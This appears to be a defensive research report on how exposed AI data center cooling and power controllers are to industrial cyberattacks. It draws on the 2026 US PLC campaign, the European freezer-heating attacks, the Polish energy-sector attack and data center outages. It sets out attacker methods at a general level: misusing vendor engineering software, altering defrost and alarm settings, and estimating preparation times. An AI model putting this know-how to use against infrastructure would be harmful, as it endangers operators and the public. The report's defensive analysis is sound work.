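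Dragos estimates that a working version of ZionSiphon would take months, mostly to research desalination and the particular victim, and would probably require breaking into the victim's network to collect information. ZionSiphon's developer could produce code that attempts Modbus writes but didn't know what to write or where. The sample dates from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with current AI models, which are much better at programming and could also read published register lists for standard chillers and UPS units. For a plant with custom control logic, an attacker with a better model would still need information that the owner has not published.

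## Do attackers still need a special toolkit?

Two campaigns in 2026 did serious harm, apparently without TRITON, Pipedream or FrostyGoop. In the United States, attackers rewrote the control logic of water and energy PLCs using engineering software that the PLCs' makers sell. In Europe, attackers heated supermarket freezers by changing settings in the systems that manage them. Engineering software also works on PLCs that Pipedream doesn't support, including the ones whose use in data centers is best documented. A data center can therefore be exposed even if none of its equipment appears in a malware report.

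### Water and energy controllers in the United States

The main account of the American campaign is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with CISA, the National Security Agency and other agencies, published on April 7 and expanded on July 22. The attackers ran the PLC makers' programming software on rented servers and connected to PLCs that owners had left reachable from the internet. They had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March.

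In April, the FBI and its partners named Rockwell's CompactLogix and Micro850 lines as targets and Siemens equipment as a possible target. The July update added Siemens' S7-1200 and Schneider Electric's Modicon M340. The M340, which Schneider suggests for critical buildings, is not on CISA's list of Pipedream targets.

The tampering also looked more serious by July. The agencies had first reported that the attackers copied project files and falsified the values on operators' screens. They added that the attackers had then changed or deleted control logic, which disabled shutdowns and alarms. A process could then become unsafe without warning to the operators.

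At one victim, the attackers loaded an altered project file into a PLC. The FBI found that they had kept the logic that later parts of the process needed, but had added code to override the instructions for staying within safe limits. This took more care than crashing a PLC, because someone had to work out what each part of the program did. But this is one case, and the agencies don't say what the PLC controlled, how long the attackers studied it or whether they damaged anything. Across the campaign, the agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases."

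The copied project files probably made this easier, because such files often include the names engineers gave to pumps, valves and limits. An attacker with FrostyGoop sees only numbered registers. Engineering software can therefore save an attacker some site-specific engineering as well as the work of communicating with the PLC.

The agencies call the attacks "opportunistic targeting" and say they are not highlighting a new vulnerability. The PLCs were misconfigured, and the attackers targeted the ones they could reach. Attacks on US water systems continued into the summer. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that the attacks have increased support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to protect them.

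### Eighteen months of preparation

The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran, but *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems* (Poireault, 2026) points out that they don't name the group. They compare the campaign to one that began in November 2023, in which a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices. The agencies link CyberAv3ngers to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Unitronics also markets its PLCs to makers of data center cooling equipment.

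Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (November 30, 2026) attributes attacks on water and energy organizations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers. The group was defacing operators' screens in 2023 and has since moved on to manipulating safety controls. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes the research, the group spent 18 months building up a set of rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 65. Every month from March to June 2026, the group added software for another range of industrial products to one of them.

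The group could apparently prepare for another manufacturer's products by installing that manufacturer's software. Pipedream's developers had to write their own code for CODESYS, and it was unreliable until Dragos repaired it. A manufacturer's software works because paying customers depend on it, and the manufacturer updates it when new controllers come out.

The group did have some tools of its own. C4, the French government body that coordinates responses to cyber crises, says in *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) that Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guard unit behind the CyberAv3ngers name, has had scripts for finding, accessing and controlling Schneider Electric, Siemens and Rockwell equipment since at least June 2024. C4 doesn't describe the scripts further, so it is unclear what they add to the makers' software. They may mainly save time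 when there are many devices to try. Scripts like these are probably much easier to write than Pipedream was. According to US authorities cited in Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*, hackers targeting Siemens controllers now use AI to generate such scripts.

Engineering software is not ICS malware under Wylie's definition, because its developers didn't intend harm. An attack that used only engineering software would add no entry to Dragos' list of nine, however much damage it did. Such an attack is also harder to detect than one that uses malware. IntelFusions notes that the attackers' traffic could resemble an engineer's authorized work, and antivirus software has no basis for flagging a product that the owner may well use too.

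### Heating the freezers

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, according to C4. Most were stores of large chains such as Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, but the attackers also hit small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the French security company Sekoia, reports that a second wave reached around a dozen European countries on the night of November 1. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports more than 50 affected stores in Belgium and smaller numbers in several other countries.

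Many of the stores used system managers from the Danish company Danfoss, which confirmed to B.T. that the November attacks also involved its products (*Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb*, 2026). *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* (Doriane, 2026) explains that these devices manage a store's refrigeration centrally. Operators can monitor equipment, review alarms and adjust temperatures through a web page, which some owners had left open to the internet. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least two French supermarkets with devices from another brand, Dixell, also had problems with their stock.

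The attackers misused the freezers' routine defrost function. Frost builds up on a freezer's cooling coil, and the controller periodically melts it. Many freezers do this by stopping the cooling and running an electric heater until the coil reaches a set temperature. C4 found that the attackers had raised the defrost settings to high temperatures, and it reports fires in at least 15 cases.

In the second wave, a Swedish supermarket said that its freezers had been hacked. The attackers set them to 50 °C, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket refrigeration systems spreads across Europe* (2026). On the same night, attackers set cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to 110 °C before staff intervened, according to Sekoia. The attackers also changed alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would notice nothing for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France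 blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). Managers at the affected French retailers said they could lose tens of millions of euros from spoiled food and lost trade.

The attackers may have needed an exploit to get in, but they didn't need a toolkit like Pipedream to control the equipment afterward, because all of these changes used ordinary settings. Sekoia describes the affected Danfoss systems as unpatched, and its decoy systems recorded someone using a new exploit against Danfoss controllers. Several flaws were already public. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series* had described one that allowed an attacker to bypass authentication, although nothing in that notice connects it to the attacks. In August, Danfoss and Copeland, whose products include the Dixell systems, released or recommended updates for other flaws that Claroty's researchers had found.

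### How good is the evidence against Iran?

C4 attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh on November 9. Its best evidence is that the attackers used the same servers, in the same period, to survey Schneider Electric equipment at small power and water plants. They did this over Modbus, using a method C4 associates with the unit. The other evidence is weaker. C4 found traces of Persian on the servers, but another group could have planted them. The attackers used the unit's usual scanning tool, which doesn't prove much either, and a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicized the attack a day after it became known.

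In a rival claim, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, took responsibility on November 4 in a video that named Danfoss and Dixell equipment. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, considers their claim unproven but notes that both had shown an interest in such equipment before the attacks. C4's statement on the October attacks is more credible because it draws on an investigation and gives reasons. France was confident enough to summon the Iranian ambassador and announce that it would seek European sanctions, according to SecurityWeek's *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (2026). But C4's statement doesn't cover the November wave, so responsibility for that wave is less certain, though Sekoia saw the same methods in both.

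The dispute changes little about the technical risk for a data center operator. If the pro-Russian groups did it, at least two sets of attackers are interested in this kind of equipment.

### Why a freezer is a closer comparison than a refinery

The TRITON attackers prepared for a single refinery and still shut it down by mistake. The refrigeration attackers affected about 700 sites in one night, apparently without studying each one. They could do this because the defrost temperature setting does much the same thing in every store. Each store's installers had already connected the setting to the right equipment and given it a label that a technician would understand.

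Site transfer, the hardest of the three levels of reuse at a refinery, therefore took almost no effort. The attackers didn't need register lists or a copy of the control logic. C4 also reports an attack on Schneider Electric equipment at small French hydroelectric plants, which it attributes to the same operation. It describes the effects as moderate. This may be because controllers in a power plant run logic written for that plant, so an intruder can't change them all in the same way. But C4 doesn't say how many plants were involved or what the attackers tried to do, so this is a guess.

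Data center cooling has more in common with the supermarkets than with the refinery. Data centers and supermarkets both use pumps, fans and compressors to move heat out of a building. A BMS, like a store's system manager, shows labeled temperatures and alarms for many pieces of equipment on one screen. An intruder who took over an operator's account could change a set point without knowing which protocol carries the command. Some data center equipment is also highly standardized, especially CDUs, which a campus may install in large numbers. In both places, loss of cooling is harmful without any other failure, in a data center because the servers produce heat all the time.

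The products overlap slightly as well. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that Claroty's researchers also found flaws in Trane's Tracer controllers, which manage heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings. Weaknesses of the kind found in supermarket refrigeration therefore also exist in equipment for cooling buildings, though this doesn't show that anyone has attacked a Tracer controller or that a particular data center has one.

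### Where the comparison fails

Water-cooled data halls have no equivalent of the defrost heater, which an attacker can use to heat a freezer. The servers are the only large source of heat, so the fires in France are a poor guide to what would happen in a data hall. A dense AI rack can still overheat much faster than a freezer full of food, because it produces so much heat. Servers slow down or switch off when they get too hot, and unlike thawed food, most of them are usable again once the cooling returns.

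Data centers also have a better chance of noticing in time. The French attack began on a Sunday night, when most stores had nobody watching the freezers. A large data center normally has staff on duty day and night, and its servers have their own temperature sensors, which don't depend on the BMS. An intruder who silenced every alarm in the cooling system would still have to deal with those sensors. The blood service's cold rooms may be a better parallel than the supermarkets, because staff there intervened.

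Controllers also differ in how much they let users change. A cold room has no obvious need for a 110 °C setting, yet the blood service's equipment evidently accepted one. Operators should ask their chiller and CDU suppliers about limits on settings, since the refrigeration industry's record suggests that operators can't assume such limits exist.

The comparison is weakest for cooling plants designed for one building, such as the two versions of the Sacramento plant. A single change seems unlikely to have the same effect at hundreds of such plants, though this is more plausible for a popular CDU with factory settings.

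### What the makers' software can reach

The July advisory names three engineering packages that the attackers used to copy project files. Each one also programs PLC models that the agencies did not list as targets.

| Engineering software | PLC line the attackers targeted | Supported lines with a published link to data centers | Does CISA list those lines for Pipedream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell's Studio 5000 Logix Designer | CompactLogix | ControlLogix | No |
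| Siemens' TIA Portal | S7-1200 | S7-1500 | No |
| Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure Control Expert | Modicon M340 | Modicon M340 and M580 | No |

These supported product lines are the ones that appear in the best public accounts of data center controls. An operator who owned all of them but checked only for Pipedream's targets could conclude that there was little to worry about.

Nobody has reported that CyberAv3ngers attacked a ControlLogix, an S7-1500 or an M580. These larger controllers can have stronger protections than the models in the advisory, and an attacker would face whatever passwords and access rules the owner had set. But the attacker wouldn't have to develop anything new to attempt a connection. One can no longer argue, as one could before 2026, that an attacker needs something like a new Pipedream module for each of these lines, at least if the attacker can get the software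 and reach the PLC's network.

Engineering software also has gaps, because no package covers everything its maker sells. Schneider's machine controllers, such as the M241, need a different package from the M340. A UPS or a packaged chiller may have a built-in controller that only the manufacturer's technicians can program. An attacker could then change only the settings available on its screen or over the network, as in the supermarkets. A licensed copy of the software gives an attacker device transfer but not an understanding of the plant. The attackers who overrode the safe limits at the American site still had to read the program.

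It is therefore more useful for a campus operator to record which software can program each controller, who has a copy, and which computers it can connect from than to check model numbers against a malware list. That inventory would also have covered this year's attacks before anyone published a list of targeted models.

### The victims had equipment on the internet

A good objection to applying any of this to data centers is that their equipment seems to be less exposed to the internet. The American attackers connected to PLCs directly over the internet, and the refrigeration attackers reached management pages the same way. Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems on the internet on October 11, about 1,700 of them in France. That count may be too high, because Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* found inflated figures that included decoys, but enough were real for the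 attackers to reach hundreds of stores. By contrast, Claroty found that fewer than 1% of the infrastructure devices in its data center study were directly exposed.

This objection holds for opportunistic attacks. A group that scans the internet and attacks any system that responds will find many more shops and small waterworks than AI campuses, and neither the US agencies nor C4 mentions a data center among the victims. Taking controllers off the internet is also quick. Roughly half of the exposed French systems had gone offline by the afternoon of October 12, according to IntelFusions' summary of Sekoia's work. A campus with no controllers on the internet has already avoided the method that worked in both campaigns.

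It is less reassuring against an attacker targeting a particular campus. That attacker can break into the office network first, as the intruders did in Saudi Arabia, or go through a contractor. The US agencies ask owners to warn their service providers about the campaign, because some providers monitor and maintain equipment over the internet and may not know about the threat. In one reported case, the attackers gained remote access through victims' modems. A chiller with a modem for its manufacturer's technicians could be reachable even if the operator's firewall has no openings, and the operator may not have a record of the modem.

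Once inside, the intruder may find the engineering software installed on a workstation, next to the project files for the whole plant. A special toolkit could even be a disadvantage then, because a security product might recognize it. Reaching that workstation takes months of work, which is an obstacle, but the difficulty depends little on whether Pipedream supports the PLCs.

Some of the agencies' advice therefore applies to PLCs that have never been connected to the internet. They recommend watching the network for commands that change a controller's program or operating mode, whatever software sends them, and comparing the program in each PLC with a known good copy. If a PLC has a physical switch for it, they also tell owners to set the controller to "run", which prevents remote changes to the program. Owners should check the program first, since the switch would otherwise lock in any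 changes an intruder had already made. The switch wouldn't have protected the supermarkets' food, because the attackers there changed settings that operators need to be able to adjust.

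## Why does control of one device not stop a campus?

Chillers break down and need servicing, so data centers are designed to keep running when one stops. They have spare chillers and other safeguards to keep servers from overheating, and these also help when an intruder stops a single chiller. However, the designers planned mostly for breakdowns, and an intruder may be able to stop every machine at once.

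### Spare machines and second power paths

A spare chiller can replace one that stops, whatever the cause, as long as the spare starts when needed and the same problem hasn't affected it. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* describes a 2023 failure in which neither condition fully held. Two data halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby. A dip in grid voltage stopped all five running chillers, and only one of the spares worked.

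Servers in large data centers typically have two power supplies, each connected to a separate chain of switchgear and UPS units. If an intruder opens a breaker in one chain, the servers keep running on the other. The second chain doesn't help if the same command reaches both, or if the backup fails. Amazon Web Services reports that when severe weather cut grid power to several of its Sydney facilities, the redundancy at one of them didn't work as designed. A second power chain also doesn't protect a server room whose cooling has stopped.

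### Controllers that work without a supervisor

A chiller or air handling unit usually has its own controller, which can keep working when the BMS fails. Azbil, a maker of building controls, describes a chiller controller that runs backup operations on its own if something goes wrong in the BMS. An intruder who only crashes the BMS may therefore cut off the operators' screens without stopping the servers' cooling.

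In August 2019, the control system at an AWS data center in Tokyo stopped responding. According to AWS's account (2019), a bug in another company's code had caused too many exchanges between the control system and the cooling equipment. AWS designs its cooling to run at maximum when the control system fails, and this safeguard worked in most of the data center, but in a small part the cooling shut down instead. Operators there tried a manual override called "purge" mode, which quickly blows hot air out of the building, but that failed too.

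Both fallbacks depended on the same PLCs in the air handling units that ran the normal cooling, so they offered little protection where those PLCs had also stopped responding. Staff had to check and reset the equipment by hand, with little information about its condition. Cooling returned at 3:21 p.m., almost three hours after the first servers shut down. AWS then began changing the units so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely, as it already did in the company's newest designs.

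Local control also protects against the loss of a supervisory system much better than against its misuse. If an intruder uses a working BMS to send a chiller a plausible but wrong set point, nothing triggers the chiller's controller to switch to backup operation. The controller will probably accept the value if it is within the permitted range.

### Interlocks and protection relays

Interlocks limit the damage that a false command can do to machinery. For example, an interlock can stop a chiller from running without enough water flow. But the safe state for most machines is "off", so an interlock can protect a chiller and still leave the servers without cooling. During an outage at Microsoft, staff couldn't restart the chillers by hand because the chilled water had become warmer than a set limit. They had to shut down servers until the water cooled enough. The limit may well have protected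 the chillers, but it prolonged the outage.

Protection relays react to electrical faults much faster than a person could, so they can contain some of the damage from a badly timed switching command. They don't normally block a valid command to open a breaker, and they don't detect rising temperatures in a server room. Attackers may also target digital relays, as they did with two in Poland in 2025.

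The last automatic safeguard is in the servers, which shut down when they get too hot. Shutting down helps protect the hardware but interrupts the service, and some equipment can still be damaged. AWS and Microsoft both had to replace some.

### People who can take over

Staff can switch equipment to manual, start a pump at its own panel, or reload a controller's program. They can also handle faults that nobody planned for, which interlocks cannot. After an earlier power failure, AWS decided to keep more engineers on site around the clock so they could switch the load to generators by hand before the UPS batteries ran out.

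Staffing matters most when many machines stop together. Microsoft had three staff on its campus that night, judged this too few to restart the chillers in time, and temporarily raised the team to seven. Its written procedure was also too slow for a failure of that size.

Staff can also make a failure worse. In November 2025, markets run by the exchange company CME stopped for more than ten hours after cooling failed at a data center that never lost power. The data center's owner, CyrusOne, told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually led several chillers to fail, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). An intruder who falsified the readings would give staff a harder problem than this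 unintentional mistake did.

### Ten chillers

A simple calculation shows how much spare machines help and where they stop helping. Suppose a plant has ten chillers and needs eight, and each is unavailable 5% of the time for reasons of its own, such as a worn bearing. The plant falls short when three or more are unavailable together. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten are unavailable is

C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*),

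where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chillers from ten. This gives 59.87% for none, 31.51% for one and 7.46% for two, which leaves about 1.2% for a shortfall.

A fault that stops all ten chillers and is present 5% of the time would raise the total chance of a shortfall to about 6%. The plant always falls short during that 5%, and it falls short 1.2% of the remaining time, which gives 5% + (95% × 1.2%). Buying two more chillers would hardly help. With twelve, the chance of a shortfall from independent faults drops to about 0.02%, but the total is still just over 5%.

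A shared fault present 5% of the time would be intolerable in a real plant, but even one present 1% of the time would nearly double the original chance of a shortfall, to 2.1%. The Microsoft failure also seems very unlikely to have been a coincidence of independent faults. If its five working chillers had each been unavailable 5% of the time, independently, all five would have been down together about 0.00003% of the time.

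Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, which *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines as the concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In a cyberattack, the shared cause could be the intruder's command, and the coupling mechanism could be a password or program that all ten chillers have in common. A redundant pair of PLCs has the same weakness if both run the same control logic. The second PLC protects against a broken part in the first, but not against a harmful change that an intruder loads into both.

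The percentages don't predict the chance of an attack, because an intruder doesn't choose targets or times at random. Someone who has learned to stop one chiller will probably try the others, and can wait for a hot afternoon, when the plant needs all eight rather than the four it might need on a cool night.

### From one hall to a whole campus

A campus has another kind of redundancy if its buildings have separate cooling and power plants. The accidents at AWS and Microsoft affected only part of a site. In May 2026, several cooling units failed together in one AWS data hall in the eastern United States, and the racks they cooled had to shut down. According to The Stack (2026), the rest of the region was unaffected, and AWS moved most of its services' traffic elsewhere.

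Customers can lose this protection by the way they arrange their software. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ran the five computers that matched its trades close together for speed. The cooling failure took down three of them, which was enough to stop trading for hours (InfoQ, *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading Outage*, 2026). AI training may be similarly sensitive because thousands of processors work on one job and losing some can interrupt it, although the job can usually resume from a saved copy.

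Accidents are an imperfect guide to attacks because a voltage dip or a software bug affects whatever is connected to it, while an intruder can move between buildings whose control networks are linked. How far the intruder gets depends partly on how much the buildings have in common.

### Thirty farms in one day

An attack on Poland's energy sector on December 29, 2025, is the best public evidence of what attackers can do when many sites repeat the same configuration. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, says that the attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms may have had different owners, but the substations that connect them to the grid had much the same equipment.

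Every affected farm used the same brand of firewall, set up to let users log in from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs, but it had information that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password might have given access to several farms. Behind the firewalls, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. The attackers disabled remote terminal units, the controllers that exchange readings and commands with the grid operator, and reset the devices that connect serial equipment to the network. They appear to have at least partly automated this work.

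The grid operator lost remote monitoring and control of the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation, so the continued output does not prove that the farms' safeguards would have held. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time, which is another form of redundancy.

The same attackers did more harm at a plant they studied individually. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private cellular network that the grid operator used to communicate with its customers' equipment. Any device on the network could contact any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread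 elsewhere.

After a week of reconnaissance, the intruders stopped three Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password. One was an S7-1500, from the line that Siemens describes as typical of the data centers it equips. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff, who at first blamed a contractor doing maintenance, reset the PLCs and reloaded the control logic from backups while the intruders were still in the network.

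Reuse had limits at the plant. The attackers failed to log in to its firewall with a username linked to the company that installs remote control systems at renewable energy sites. They also failed to connect to its Schneider Electric motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. The Polish attack suggests that repeated configurations made it easy to disable devices at many sites, but that interrupting a physical process took some study of the site. Trained staff with backups undid the damage quickly.

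A campus connected to the high-voltage grid also has a substation, and it may have similar remote terminal units and cellular links. Its cooling plant is different, but a campus with ten buildings could use the same passwords and configurations in all of them.

### Published designs for AI data centers

Custom control logic and mixed equipment still make an attack harder to reuse. ControlSoft found large differences even between sites its client had expected to be the same.

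Manufacturers are now trying to remove much of this variation from AI data centers. Nvidia (2026) has published a reference design for a complete AI facility, with contributions from Schneider Electric, Siemens, Eaton, Vertiv and the cooling company Trane. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and Partners Define a Repeatable Blueprint for AI Factory Data Centers* reports that Siemens, Schneider, Trane and nVent have introduced power, control and cooling designs that fit Nvidia's. Customers want faster construction and more standardized facilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's blueprint is partly for newcomers with little experience building such sites, who could use it with minimal redesign. They seem the least likely to change the controls.

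Schneider's "plug-and-play" controls design manages redundancy across the CDUs and the panels that distribute power to the racks, according to Schneider Electric (2025). That should make failures easier to handle, but the system that brings in spare equipment could become a shared point of failure unless each unit can take over without it.

It is still unclear how closely customers follow these designs, and several companies offer competing ones. Siemens describes its PLC-based blueprint as adaptable and open to other makers' components, so two customers could start from it and end up with different controllers. Their campuses could also have different passwords, networks and backup arrangements.

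An intruder is more likely to be able to reuse an attack within one campus than between campuses. An owner who constructs several buildings in quick succession has good reasons to use one design, one integrator (the contractor that connects and programs the controls) and one model of CDU. An intruder who obtained the control logic for the first building might then understand most of the others. Much of that knowledge could be useless at a second campus with another integrator and another climate. Standardization probably helps an intruder more by increasing the number of buildings they could affect after a successful first attack than by making the first attack easier.

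A repeated design also helps defenders. It gets more testing than a unique one, and an operator who finds a mistake in one building knows where to look in the others.

### What would a mixture of controllers cost?

The obvious remedy for a common-cause failure is diversity, which means using different equipment for the same job. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives reviewers guidance on evaluating diversity in a reactor's digital controls. Data centers have lower stakes and more machines than nuclear plants, and the ten-chiller example shows why diversity could be expensive for them.

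In the table, every plant needs eight chillers. Each of the two controller types has a fault that is present 5% of the time and stops every chiller that uses that type. The two faults are independent.

| Plant | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Ten chillers, one type of controller | 6% |
| Ten chillers, five with each type | 11% |
| Twenty chillers, ten with each type | 0.4% |

Mixing controllers without adding chillers makes a shortfall more likely, because there are now two shared faults and either one leaves at most five chillers running. But it makes a complete loss of cooling much less likely, since the shared faults would stop all ten chillers 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. An operator with five working chillers could keep some of the servers on. Keeping all of them on requires each group of chillers to be able to handle nearly the whole load alone, which in this example means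 buying twice as many chillers.

The operator would also need a second set of engineering software, spare parts and updates, and technicians who know both systems. It would have to test every new program twice, and connecting the two systems would create more chances for mistakes. Mixing brands would also give up some of the speed that draws customers to reference designs. And two brands may be less independent than they look if both use CODESYS, or if one BMS account can command both.

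Some kinds of diversity are much cheaper. In Poland, the operator computers that survived at some farms had a different administrator password from the others, which the attackers tried and failed to guess. After the attack, CISA advised owners to require integrators and suppliers to enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology. An operator can also load new control logic into one building at a time, so that a bad program doesn't reach them all at once. It can keep the buildings' control networks separate too, though that makes it less convenient to run a campus from one control room. A manual cooling mode that bypasses the PLCs, like the one AWS adopted after Tokyo, adds wiring and needs regular testing, but it works with any brand of controller.

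## How much site-specific engineering would an attack on one AI campus still need?

A skilled group could probably cause a nuisance at an AI campus within weeks. An outage of several hours would likely take months to prepare, and lasting damage to much of the power or cooling plant would likely take a year or more. These estimates are based on a few attacks on other kinds of facility, since there seems to be no public account of sabotage of a data center's controllers. Existing tools save the most time on sending commands to a controller, which was rarely the slowest part of those attacks.

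### How long did earlier attacks take?

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The security company Symantec traced an early version to 2007 and found preparations from as early as November 2005. It estimated that a later version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The code changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. According to the New York Times, the attackers had practiced on centrifuges of the same type in Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke, roughly a tenth of those installed, and the plant kept enriching uranium.

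Industroyer, which Dragos calls CRASHOVERRIDE, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. It supported four industrial protocols, so it could open a substation's breakers with ordinary commands. The attackers also tried to disable protection relays. Dragos concluded in 2019 that they did this to cause physical damage when staff restored power, but that the attempt failed because of a programming mistake. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied the operation, estimates that preparation took more than two years.

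The same group, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, tried again in April 2022 with Industroyer2. The program reused code from 2016 but supported only one protocol, and its developers had written the addresses of the victim's equipment into it. They would have had to produce a new version to use it elsewhere. The security company ESET found that they had built this version about two weeks before the planned attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team said that the break-in happened no later than February and that the team had stopped the attack.

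| Attack | Published preparation time | What the attackers prepared for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (found 2010) | Several years | The centrifuges of one plant | About 1,000 centrifuges probably destroyed |
| Industroyer (2016) | More than two years | One substation | Outage of about an hour |
| TRITON (2017) | About a year in the network, then two months of attempts | The safety controllers of one refinery | Two unintended shutdowns |
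| Industroyer2 (2022) | At least five weeks | Particular substations | Stopped, according to Ukraine |
| Lviv (2024) | Nine months | One city's heating controllers | Most residents probably without heating for less than a day |
| US PLC campaign (2026) | 18 months | Any reachable PLC from several makers | Disruption and losses in a few cases |
| European refrigeration (2026) | Not published | Standard settings, at about 700 French sites in one night | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires |

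These times are hard to compare because most run from the break-in to the attack, including any weeks in which the intruders did nothing. The Lviv attackers, for example, may have been waiting for winter. The group behind the US campaign spent its 18 months on servers and software that it could use against many victims.

Preparation seems to get shorter when a group attacks the same kind of target again. In October 2022, the group behind Industroyer caused another Ukrainian power outage, using a function of the utility's own control software. Mandiant estimated that the group had access to the control system for up to three months and might have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. By then the group had been attacking Ukrainian power companies for seven years. That experience may have saved more time than its code did, and someone who bought or stole the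 code would not gain the experience.

### Where the time goes

Attackers would have to get access, learn about the site, produce a physical effect, and handle timing and testing. Existing tools help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Industrial toolkits do little to help attackers gain access, because most of their functions are useful only to someone who can already reach the controllers. Attackers in 2026 gained access faster mostly because owners had left equipment on the internet. If a campus has taken its controllers off the internet, attackers still have to do the access work that took about a year at the Saudi refinery.

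Tools save somewhat more of the work of learning about the site. Engineering software can copy a PLC's program, and Pipedream can read the names of values on an OPC UA server, but neither shows what happens in the building when one of those values changes. Reading values takes so little effort that it goes on constantly. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus registers in three months of 2025, aimed at over 14,000 internet addresses. All the attempts to write to registers came from a single machine.

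Existing tools most reduce the work of controlling a device. TRITON's developers had to work out the internals of a safety controller, while an intruder with the right engineering software can load a program into many PLCs on the first day. But the intruder still needs to know the site to decide what the program should do.

Timing and testing have hardly become easier. Realistic tests might have caught the kind of mistakes that exposed TRITON and spoiled part of Industroyer. An attacker can buy one coolant distribution unit (CDU) and experiment on it, but can't buy a copy of a campus with its servers running. The attacker may also have to wait for hot weather.

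Even a perfect tool for controlling the devices might save little time. Suppose an attack takes twelve months: three for gaining access, five for learning about the site, two for controlling the devices, and two for timing and testing. A tool that eliminated the device work would shorten the attack to ten months. A method that also halved the time spent on access and learning about the site would shorten it to six. These figures are invented, but in most of the cases above the attackers do seem to have spent more time on the network and the plant than on the protocol.

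### Why damage takes more knowledge than disruption

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi argue in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) that people call industrial systems easy to attack because they confuse disruption with deliberate manipulation. They use "process comprehension" to mean an understanding of the physical and digital components that keep a service running safely. An attacker needs almost none of it to flood a network with traffic, but a lot to cause a particular physical result without anyone noticing until it happens.

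Green and colleagues demonstrated this on a small laboratory water system, aiming to overfill one tank while the operators' screens looked normal. No single device held all the necessary information. The PLC's program showed the logic, but a copy taken from the PLC could lack the engineers' comments and labels, without which it was extremely difficult to interpret. The screens' configuration showed what operators would see. Only the piping diagram showed the mechanical parts, such as one-way valves that no command could override. Green and colleagues describe matching these sources to one another as one of the most time-consuming tasks.

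The laboratory had two tanks and a handful of controllers, and a campus cooling plant has far more equipment. However, Green and colleagues didn't measure how long the work took or try it on a plant they hadn't set up themselves. They point out that many of the useful documents are on ordinary office computers, where an intruder can steal them with ordinary methods. An intruder could therefore get site knowledge from whichever copy of the drawings is least protected, which may be a contractor's.

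A nuisance attack on a campus could crash a controller, blank a screen or set off a stream of false alarms. The attacker needs to know what a device is and how to reach it, and can find out the rest by trial and error. To cause an outage lasting hours, the attacker needs to know which machines the servers depend on, what would replace them, and how quickly staff could switch to manual control. The attacker has to stop enough machines at once to use up the spares, but doesn't have to understand each machine well or stay hidden for long.

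To cause lasting damage, an attacker also has to know how a machine breaks and which protections would prevent it from breaking. Damage takes longer than a shutdown, so the attacker usually has to hide the cause in the meantime. Green and colleagues found that hiding it adds much more work, because the attacker has to falsify every screen, log and remote alarm that might show the change.

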